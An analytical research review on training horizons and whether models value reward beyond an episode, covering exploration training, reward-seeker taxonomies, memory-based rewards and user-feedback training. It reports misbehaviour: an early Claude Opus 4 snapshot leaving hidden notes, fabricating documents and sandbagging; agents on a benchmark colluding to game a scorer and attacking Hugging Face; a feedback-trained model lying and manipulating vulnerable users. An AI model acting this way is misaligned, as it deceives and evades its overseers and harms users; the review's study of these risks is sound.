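Suppose that on its last attempt the model can try B and leave the result in a note. A later copy will face the same two options once, and knowing which kind of B is on offer would raise its expected reward by 0.2. The model gives up 0.1 of its own reward to leave the note only if it values the copy's reward more than half as much as its own. Models that value it at 0.3 or at zero both take A, so training can't favor one over the other. If the note reached five later copies, the total gain would be 1.0 and the threshold would fall to 0.1. The model with a weight of 0.3 would then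 leave the note, lose reward, and become less likely to leave one again.

Carlsmith proposes this kind of training for the coin collector. Developers would offer it the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it not to accept. He thinks this could work while the model doesn't know it is in training, although he isn't sure developers could make the offers varied enough. Once the model understands its situation, it may decline the offer to protect its goal, and its refusal would look the same as indifference to later coins.

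### When the model can't tell which attempt is last

A trial with a random ending removes even the pressure against habit. Suppose that after each attempt the trial continues with probability *p*. Trying B for the first time costs 0.1 and gains 0.2 on each later attempt, and the expected number of later attempts is *p*/(1 − *p*). Trying B is therefore worthwhile when

$$0.2 \times \frac{p}{1-p} > 0.1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

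The answer is the same on the first attempt and the fiftieth, because the number of attempts so far says nothing about how many are left. Setting *p* to one half gives trials with an average length of two attempts, which makes them easy to compare with trials of exactly two:

| | Always two attempts, number stated | Continues with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 2 | 2 |
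| Net gain from trying B on the first attempt | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Net gain from trying B for the first time on the second | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Under the random schedule, half of all attempts turn out to be the last. Trying B for the first time loses 0.1 on those attempts and gains 0.3 on average on the others. The model's input doesn't show whether an attempt is the last, so the best policy explores even when it is, and training can't teach the model to stop exploring at the end.

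Rentschler and Roberts ended their tasks at random in this way. Language-model trials need some upper limit on attempts, if only because the context fills up, so the model could in principle learn to recognize the last allowed attempt. With *p* at one half and a limit of ten attempts, only about one trial in 500 would reach it.

Ending tasks at random times doesn't teach a model to value reward on the next task. What it learned about the old task is useless on the new one, and its earlier actions get no credit for the new reward. Random endings only leave the model without practice at stopping exploration when the end is known. If such a model keeps exploring after a user says "this is your last attempt," the reason may be that it never lost reward in training by ignoring such statements. Deployment often resembles the random schedule, since an assistant seldom knows whether a user will come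 back.

### Reaching further without valuing more

An agent's abilities can also extend past the horizon it trained on without the agent valuing outcomes that far ahead. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether agents that had learned to reach nearby goals could also reach distant ones. The experimenter gives the agent its goal, such as a position in a maze.

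Their central idea is *planning invariance*. A planning-invariant agent takes the same action whether its instruction is to reach the final goal or a waypoint on the best route there. The agent in their proof chooses actions by a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance. The proof then works by doubling:

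1. Assume that the agent acts optimally for every goal within a distance *c*, from every starting point.
2. For a goal up to 2*c* away, a waypoint halfway along the best route lies within *c*, so the agent acts optimally when it heads for the waypoint.
3. By planning invariance, it takes the same action when it heads for the goal itself. It therefore acts optimally up to 2*c*.
4. The same argument extends the range to 4*c*, 8*c* and so on.

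Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method designed around the triangle inequality and near 0.5 for several others. An agent that always succeeds at the trained distance should succeed about half the time at eight times that distance if its η is 0.8, and one time in eight if its η is 0.5. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away. Some methods still had some success beyond 10 metres, but none generalized perfectly.

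These agents never choose between a near goal and a distant one. An agent that can walk 40 metres to a goal may have no tendency to give up a reward 5 metres away for a larger one at 40. Likewise, if a language model trained on day-long projects can plan a month-long one, it may have learned only to break long tasks into short ones, and may still work only for the score at the end. The ability to plan further ahead does make any longer-term concern more consequential, because a model that cares about next year but can't plan for it will have little effect on it.

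Language-model agents often keep to the episode length they were trained on. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a web-browsing agent trained with a limit of five steps often stopped early in tests that allowed many more. An agent trained with a limit of 20 steps initially learned to associate exploratory actions, such as going back or trying random links, with high reward. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) offers an explanation for the early stopping. If only answers that finish within the training length earn reward, training implicitly penalizes longer ones, and the model tends to stop near that length even when it has room to continue.

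Training on longer runs can cause the opposite problem. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at horizons labelled 4K to 16K. On a task involving the text editor vim, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23.1. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting flaw, and repeated the same correction or broke the script. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors.

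Five successes against three is a small difference. But in the aggregate figures, successful runs also took longer at 16K, where 81% finished within 20 rounds, compared with 89% at 8K. These agents seem to have learned how long to keep working better than they learned when further work is worthwhile. Carrying on too long or stopping early doesn't by itself show how much an agent cares about the future.

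### Reward on this episode or on all of them

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about models that pursue reward itself. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants only the reward that reinforces its present action. A *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants reward for a wider "self," such as every copy that runs on the same weights. After exploration training, both would accept a poor first attempt to do better on the third, but only the beyond-episode seeker would also give up present reward for reward in a later trial.

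Redwood Research classes on-episode reward-seekers as a kind of *fitness-seeker*, an AI that pursues reward, influence over how the deployed model behaves, or something closely tied to these. The classification comes from the behavioral selection model, which traces how an AI's actions lead to reward and then to influence in deployment. A fitness-seeker's goal lies along that path, while a schemer's goal is something the influence would later let it achieve. Both can score close to the maximum, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as how simple the motive is.

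Redwood Research argues that training might not preserve long-term goals. A schemer has to reason that it should perform well now because doing so serves its goal. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it might disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward directly. The argument applies less strongly to a beyond-episode reward-seeker, which already wants reward and differs from that model only in whose reward it counts. The essay about on-episode and beyond-episode pursuit adds that any reward-seeker must already understand how its developers score it, so it has much of the knowledge it would need to protect its goal.

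That essay's best reason to expect on-episode seekers is that training episodes may interact. If a model earns a separate reward for confessing that it cheated, a beyond-episode seeker might give up that reward and keep quiet so that later copies could go on cheating. Copies that share a codebase might also neglect their own tasks to help each other. In both cases, training favours on-episode seekers.

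The reply is that most current training keeps episodes apart, so this pressure may hardly exist yet. Where it does exist, a model could protect its wider goal by temporarily acting as if it sought only reward within the current episode. The essay argues that models are unlikely to be able to do this reliably soon. A model that wants paperclips isn't tempted to pursue them in training because it knows it can't make many. A model that wants reward beyond the episode can easily gain some by covering for another copy of itself, and this temptation is likely to lead it into mistakes. The change from wide to narrow reward-seeking may also be so small that training makes it before the model has learned to resist.

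The essay's argument for the wider motive is based on how models learn to think of themselves. Their training text refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one, and developers then train a consistent character across them. When such a model starts to pursue reward, it might naturally take "my reward" to include every copy's reward. As evidence, the essay describes a case in which researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, although nobody would use the classifier on that episode. This is weak evidence, according to the essay, because the researchers had deliberately built the model to cheat.

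Developers' tests could also favour models that seek reward beyond the current episode. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting and see whether it accepts. A model that seeks reward only within the episode should accept, since it doesn't care whether developers release it afterwards. A model that seeks reward beyond the episode has a reason to decline and hide its motive. If developers discard the models that accept, they may be selecting for concern about later episodes, even though training never rewarded it.

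The essay tentatively assigns 55% to on-episode seekers among reward-seeking models in the near future, 25% to beyond-episode seekers that protect their goal, and 20% to beyond-episode seekers that don't. The last two add up to 45%, or nearly even odds that a reward-seeking model values reward beyond the trained horizon. These figures are one group's judgements, and nobody has measured how common any of the three types is.

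A motive limited to the short term in training could also extend to the longer term in use. Redwood Research thinks that if a mostly short-sighted model also has a slight attachment to some long-term goal, that goal is somewhat likely to become dominant as the model reflects, because the model has less reason to preserve its short-sighted goals. Redwood Research also raises the possibility of distant incentives, where a model is motivated only by reward for its present actions but is indifferent to when the reward arrives. If such a model expects future AIs to take power and reward those that helped them, it could behave much like a schemer. An AI that had already taken power would need very little of its resources to provide that reward. But the model may be too short-sighted to care about such a late reward, and developers could delete the records needed to deliver it.

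The most pressing question about exploration training may be how long the model thinks its episode is, a question Redwood Research raises about reward-seekers in general. Exploration training teaches a model that the episode can continue after it returns to the starting position. When its context contains notes from an earlier attempt, reward from the next attempt still counts. A deployed assistant with a memory file also starts each session afresh, with notes from earlier sessions. It could treat a long series of user sessions as one trial and give up reward now for reward in later sessions, even if it has no goal beyond what it takes to be the episode. An experimenter could test for this by giving an exploration-trained model notes from unrelated earlier tasks and checking whether it becomes more willing to sacrifice reward for later tasks.

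## When training rewards influence over later episodes and users

An early action can raise later reward in two ways. It can give the model *information* that improves its later choices, or it can *influence* the world or the people the model will meet, so that the same choices earn more reward.

In the two-option problem, trying B helps later attempts only by giving the model information. If the model already knew that it had the bad kind of B, it would have no reason to try it. The same check works for any action. If the action would still raise later reward when the model already knew everything the action could reveal, that gain comes from influence.

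A model can't influence later attempts by changing a maze that resets, but whole-trial scoring doesn't distinguish influence from information. If a door the model forced open in the first attempt stayed open in the second, this scoring would credit forcing the door in the same way as looking down the side passage.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners in worlds that don't reset. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Some of these shifts are welcome. For example, a good collision alarm makes the collisions it predicts rarer.

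Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise. A learner can also miss a revealed incentive because the task is too hard, so they built "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should act on an incentive that training reveals.

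Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | ½ | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always loses ½ now and adds 1 to the next step's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The agent observes nothing, so it can't learn anything about its situation by cooperating, and the later gain comes entirely from its influence on the next step's reward.

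If each step were an episode in a trial of three, exploration training would favour cooperating at first. With the cross-episode factor of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues use, cooperating in the first episode is worth −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. In the last episode, cooperating loses 0.5 with no later gain, so the best policy is to defect. A model that stops making sacrifices on its final attempt might have been seeking influence rather than information.

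Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only present reward counted. A learner passes their test by defecting and fails by cooperating, because cooperation stands for behavior designers may not want, such as changing users to make them easier to predict.

### Why an outer loop can reveal the incentive

Agents trained with a basic policy gradient passed because they almost never learned to cooperate. Many failed once the researchers added *population-based training*, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many learners in parallel. After every *T* steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly adjusts the settings. The researchers ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

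The reward on each step shows why the two loops pull in opposite directions. It is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{cooperated last step}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{cooperates now}] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where each indicator **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The inner loop treats the last step as fixed, so cooperating more can only lower the reward it counts. But a learner that keeps cooperating with probability *c* also cooperated on the last step with probability *c*. Its average reward is *c* − ½*c* − ½ = ½*c* − ½, which rises with *c*. Selection compares learners on reward that their own earlier actions helped to produce, so it favours the cooperators.

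Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. The failure occurred only when the population was large enough and the intervals were short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

Some populations failed even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. The other part is that a learner's actions are correlated over time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and now gets the benefit. Suppose all but one of the learners cooperate and get 0. The defector gets ½ on its first step, and selection may copy it. From its second step on, its own earlier defection lowers what it gets to −½, less than the cooperators get.

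Two further experiments tested these explanations separately. In one, the outer loop used a policy gradient instead of population-based training and maximized total reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1.

The other experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. Q-learning here keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection.

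In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages staying near −0.07. In the other runs it settled on defection. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it occurred only when they gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and getting −½, and set the initial state as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect such failures to be common.

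A second unit test used ordinary prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one removes the variation in the other on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces it later. Ordinary training passed this test too, while population-based training with large populations often failed.

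In exploration training, the inner loop is the model's use of its context, and the outer loop is designed to reward later attempts. In the 2020 experiments, the inner loop was a training algorithm that changed the weights and ignored later reward. The outer loop selected among the results, and a developer might add such a loop only to tune a learning rate. The environment also kept running between selections, whereas each LaMer trial starts afresh. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about exploration training on tasks that reset. They bear more directly on systems where one process trains the weights and another chooses which weights to keep.

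### A simulated recommender and a partial remedy

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the effect would appear in something closer to a real product, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each visitor would click, and its prediction determined the top article. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and types that liked what they saw became more likely to visit.

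The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so users changed no matter how the network was trained. They tested whether an outer loop would make the changes larger. They compared 20 learners with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Typically, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

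More accurate recommenders might simply cause more change, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with larger shifts only above about 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts at low accuracy. The overall pattern appeared only when the simulation's mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than the users' interests did.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel copies of the environment and move to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the extra 1 goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's score relative to the others, so selection stops favouring cooperation.

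In the unit tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning runs passed. Some small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, swapping had no significant effect on the shifts under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. The researchers suggest that the method doesn't suit the recommender because the copies grow different over time, so a learner moved to a new copy may face users who need different recommendations.

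### Memory that later sessions read

A language model that writes notes for later sessions can influence them, but training rewards this influence only if the results of those sessions count towards the writer's reward. Recent methods differ on whether they count these results.

*Learning to Remember* (2026) connects the two directly. The model first processes material in memory sessions and later answers questions in separate sessions. The reward for a memory session is

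$$R_{\text{mem}} = 0.5\,r_{\text{tool}} + \bar{r}_{\text{outcome}},$$

where $r_{\text{tool}}$ measures whether the model's tool calls were valid and $\bar{r}_{\text{outcome}}$ is the average result of the later question sessions. If a note makes later answers better, the update reinforces the writing of the note. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a model to reorganize an agent's memories between sessions, also rewards performance on later tasks. It randomly hides memory entries to estimate how much each one helps, and penalizes redundant ones.

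Assigning credit to a note is harder when there are several sessions. Two runs can start the second session with different memories, so one may do better there because it started with a more useful memory rather than because it acted better. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses this with an objective designed to assign credit fairly across sessions.

Other methods do not reward a model for its influence on later episodes or users. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains a model to write reflections that will help it work with the same user again. The reward depends on whether a reflection captures the preferences the user insisted on in the session just ended, so the results of the next session don't affect the update. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a model learns to save files before losing its earlier context. Training credits the files for later success, but only within one episode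 and for one user.

Some deployed memory systems don't train the model. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have fixed weights and a shared memory. A tool description tells them to save lessons so that "future agents handle similar requests better." An agent that spends time saving lessons might care about later agents or might just be following the instruction. Either way, the system doesn't reinforce the habit.

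Most of these notes carry information, but rewarding later results would also reinforce leaving the next session instructions for fooling the scorer. Either way, a later session that counts towards the writer's reward is within the trained horizon.

The same condition applies when copies of a model share an environment such as a codebase. If one copy tidies the code and another works faster as a result, training credits the tidying for the faster work only if the two copies share a reward. An exception is when training cuts an episode short and replaces the missing reward with an estimate of what would have followed. If that estimate extends into the next task, training can credit actions in the current task with reward from the next.

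### Manipulation within one conversation

A model can interact with a simulated user for many turns without having any influence over that user. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) trains a model to infer a user's preferences over the course of a conversation. In one test, the researchers, not the model, changed the user's preferences at the sixth turn. In another, the preferences stayed fixed for 70 turns. The model's score for describing the user rose from 9.26 at the first turn to 52.54 at the fiftieth, so it could learn about this user, but it could not make the user easier to satisfy.

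Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave a model more scope. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, repeatedly collecting new conversations and updating the model on them:

| Setting | Length in turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use or theft |
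| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |
| Help with a booking that fails | 2 | To lie that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |

In the one-turn settings, the model earned reward by pleasing the user. Any lasting change in that user earned nothing further, because the conversation was over. The advice setting is a clearer case of influence. The simulated user decides whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore gained by changing what the user did, but the reward came within two turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

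The model also learned whom to manipulate. In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model gave it to those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It used background details to identify which users would reward manipulation, even when those details didn't describe them as gullible.

Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, filtering led the trained model to replace lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so its stated reasons would be a poor guide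 to whether it aimed at later effects.

No user returned for a second conversation in any of the four settings, so the influence that Williams and colleagues found could only affect reward within the same conversation. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what a better long-horizon method would produce.

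An extension of the advice setting could test for influence across conversations. The same simulated user would return for a second conversation, and what happened in the first would make them easier or harder to satisfy. One copy of the model would train on the rating from each conversation separately, and a second copy would train on the sum of the two ratings. To test context swapping, a third copy would also train on the sum, but with a different user in the second conversation. If only the second copy learned to accept a lower first rating in order to change the user, training would have taught it to give up present reward for influence over later conversations.

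### Retraining on what real users do

Real users return and remember their earlier visits. Whether training rewards a model for affecting later visits depends on which signals developers collect and when they collect them.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay: a heart rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days after first use. They trained a separate model to predict hearts and gave its predictions different weights in the chatbot's reward:

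| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often give one as they leave. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

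We would expect this from training with a short horizon. The chatbot's reward depended on the predicted reaction to a single message, so ending a conversation early did not reduce its reward. The developers chose the signal with returning users in mind, but no update depended on whether anyone returned. Han and colleagues suggest training on retention in future, but warn that such long-term signals are harder to model.

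*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that predicts whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up. Its developers decided against using these predictions as direct rewards because models could exploit their biases. For example, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used the predictions only to help rank sampled responses. The ranking therefore still takes into account whether the user will continue the conversation, but not whether they will return for another one.

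*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can train on user reactions without meaning to, because people share the outputs they like and some of that text ends up in the training data for the next model. The researchers simulated this with planning puzzles, keeping only correct solutions and training each new model on the best so far. After five rounds, Qwen3-4B solved about three times as many tasks in two domains and five times as many in a third.

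They also proved that training only on selected outputs is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for selected outputs and 0 for others. With real users, nobody writes down this reward, and the selection may happen long after the conversation. If people share an answer a month later because it changed how they think, retraining on it reinforces that delayed effect. But an answer gets no credit for making people more likely to share the next model's answers.

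Faster retraining doesn't necessarily lengthen the trained horizon. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company updates from user interactions about every five hours. A user who returns the next day may get a newer version, and training needn't credit that version's results to what the old version did.

A model can also change over many updates without any reward for influence. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models that repeatedly learn from their own outputs. In one experiment, simulated users give general praise or harmless style preferences, and accept refusals. Worsening behaviour after repeated updates therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to influence later users.

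Later visits can also matter when a company decides which model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company also tested the update on a small group of users and looked at their ratings and usage patterns. Four employees interviewed for Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) said users were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released.

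This arrangement resembles the two loops of the 2020 experiments. Reinforcement learning on ratings is the inner loop, and the choice among candidate models is an outer loop that takes later visits into account. But this outer loop was weak, because OpenAI chose among a handful of candidates, whereas the simulated populations failed most often with many learners and frequent selection. The outer loop also isn't needed to explain the flattery that users complained about, since ratings of single responses can reward it.

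Recommender systems already include later visits in the reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines an ideal objective in which a recommendation earns 1 if the user returns or remains active within a set period, and 0 otherwise. That objective is hard to optimize directly, so the system uses substitutes, such as the quality of the interactions that follow. A recommender earns the same reward whether it raises the return rate by learning what people find useful or by making them more dependent on it.

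Context swapping suggests a way to limit the second strategy when a company compares models. The company could reassign users to versions at random every day instead of keeping each user with one version throughout the test. If one version made people dependent, their extra visits on later days would then be spread across all the versions. The same would happen to extra visits from people who returned because a version was useful, so the company would lose much of its ability to measure lasting benefits.

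## How frontier models behave towards later sessions

Evaluators and AI companies have reported several cases in which a frontier model did something that could help other runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4 left notes for later copies of itself, and some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks to get information for other agents. A model with valuation beyond the horizon might act this way, but so might a model that is following a prompt or looking for help with its own task. Unlike the controlled experiments on influence, these situations weren't set up to separate the explanations, so it helps to ask four questions about each case:

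1. Did the act cost the model anything in its own run?
2. Could the payoff have arrived within the same run?
3. Did the prompt or the set-up suggest the act?
4. Does anything in the model's known history point to exploration training?

The second question is harder than it looks because a new session isn't always a new episode. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a session as a continuous period of interaction between an agent and a user or a controlling process. One attempt at a task can span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them, so a note for the next session may be part of the same attempt.

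### Notes left by an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, test an early snapshot of its model Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and included the findings in the model's 2025 system card (a report on its safety tests). Apollo found that the snapshot sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself, fabricated legal documents, and tried to write self-spreading programs, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

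If only a later instance could read the notes, their payoff lay outside the run. But a note takes only a few actions to write, so even a slight interest in what happens later could produce one. Apollo's system prompts also encouraged this kind of reasoning. A prompt can give a model a goal that outlasts the conversation, and leaving a note is then one way to follow the prompt.

Apollo also found the snapshot capable of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, to avoid unlearning or being withdrawn from use. Sandbagging gives up a present score for a later effect, so it is closer to valuing outcomes beyond the horizon than the notes are. But a capability found in tests of this kind is only weak evidence of how often the model would use it unprompted.

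The software developer Simon Willison picked out two passages of the system card that offer more ordinary explanations. In one, Anthropic describes an early checkpoint that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because its training data included published transcripts of that research. A model imitating that character may leave notes because the character would leave them too.

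The other passage concerns scenarios in which Claude believed it had already begun to copy itself off Anthropic's servers. It generally continued, and Anthropic saw this as too much deference to the user, who in these scenarios was a past instance of the model. Here a later instance helps an earlier one rather than the reverse, which requires no concern for the future. But this deference would make notes more effective, since a later instance would be likely to follow instructions left by an earlier one.

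None of these explanations involves training over several attempts. The notes therefore show that a frontier model can try to communicate with later instances when a prompt encourages it, but they aren't evidence about exploration training.

### What OpenAI's agents shared, and why

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a test program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Some of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

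The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

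About 37,000 of the messages offered information or ideas, and 19,000 asked questions or made requests. Agents also shared files, test results and warnings about failed experiments. Most of what they shared concerned ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked.

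METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search and was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign each agent more than one motive. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

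Most agents, then, seem to have joined the attack to find information that might still raise their own score. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports this. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck had the most to gain from help. The payoff could arrive within the same run, so joining the attack doesn't show that an agent valued anything beyond that run.

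Some sharing also helped the agent that did it. One agent sent its research notes to a newcomer that had asked for them, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research because it had the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent was still running later that day and trying out a technique that others had developed, so sharing may not have helped only its successor. Agents also seem to have saved notes on the board because their own environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, while messages on the board survived. Some notes that seem meant for a future copy may therefore be backups for the agent that wrote them.

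### Giving up a run for other agents

Besides sharing what they knew, some agents ran experiments to learn something useful to the group, even though these could crash their own environment or leave them unable to finish their task. In one early case, an agent agreed to a request to try something that might permanently end its run. Its transcript stops right after the experiment, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

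How strongly these experiments show concern for other runs depends on what the agents believed they were giving up. An experiment could make an agent fail its whole task, but many agents had already seen an answer obtained in the wrong way and were convinced that the scorer would fail them for it. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

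Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance *q* of passing its own task, and that its experiment would raise the chance of each of *N* other agents by Δ. If it counts another agent's success at *w* times its own, it should give up its run when

$$w \times N\Delta > q.$$

One agent told another that a sacrifice would save "hundreds." Suppose it would raise the chance of success of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If an agent gives each of the others a weight *w* relative to itself, it would make the sacrifice when 3*w* is greater than its own chance of success. An agent that put its own chance at 2% would need a weight of only about 0.007, while one that put it at 50% would need about 0.17. The sacrifices METR describes often look like the 2% case, so we can learn very little from them about how much the agents valued other runs.

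The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI's set-up never checked transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out. An agent that abandoned its run because it thought its score was already lost may have given up a guaranteed pass. Counting the reward that agents lost would therefore overstate how willing they were to lose reward.

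Some cases are harder to explain by an agent's own interests. Agents knew that the scorer would run only after they had submitted their answer and stopped. Some set up an automatic message to tell the other agents something about the scorer when it ran. This risked a fault that would interrupt the scoring and fail the task, and the agent itself could not use the information. Several recognized this in their reasoning. In METR's paraphrase, one noted that it would not see the message after it exited, but that sending it would be altruistic.

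A model that seeks information only for its own use would gather less as its run nears its end. On the message board, coordinators sent "recruiters" to find volunteers with little budget left, because those agents had the least to lose. To an experimenter who saw only their final actions, these agents would seem to value what happens after their runs end.

This willingness had limits. The agent that first suggested these messages later planned a more ambitious version for its own submission. It estimated that the plan could help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it removed the message minutes before submitting. It may have cared about the others as much as the agents that volunteered did, but it thought its own answer would probably pass, so it had something to lose.

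Pressure from other agents also complicates the evidence, because an agent that treats their messages as instructions could give up its own run without valuing their runs. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it to honour the commitment, since its own score was already lost. The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

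An agent's written account of its motives deserves as much caution as a model's stated patience with money. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarize these passages, and worried that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The transcripts also came only from agents that had used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so they don't show how common the behaviour was among all the agents.

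Most of the agents that benefited were running at the same time as the agents that helped them. But on July 19, agents in a later run, built on a different OpenAI model, found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used them to regain access. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents left them there to help later runs.

### How training could have taught agents to help

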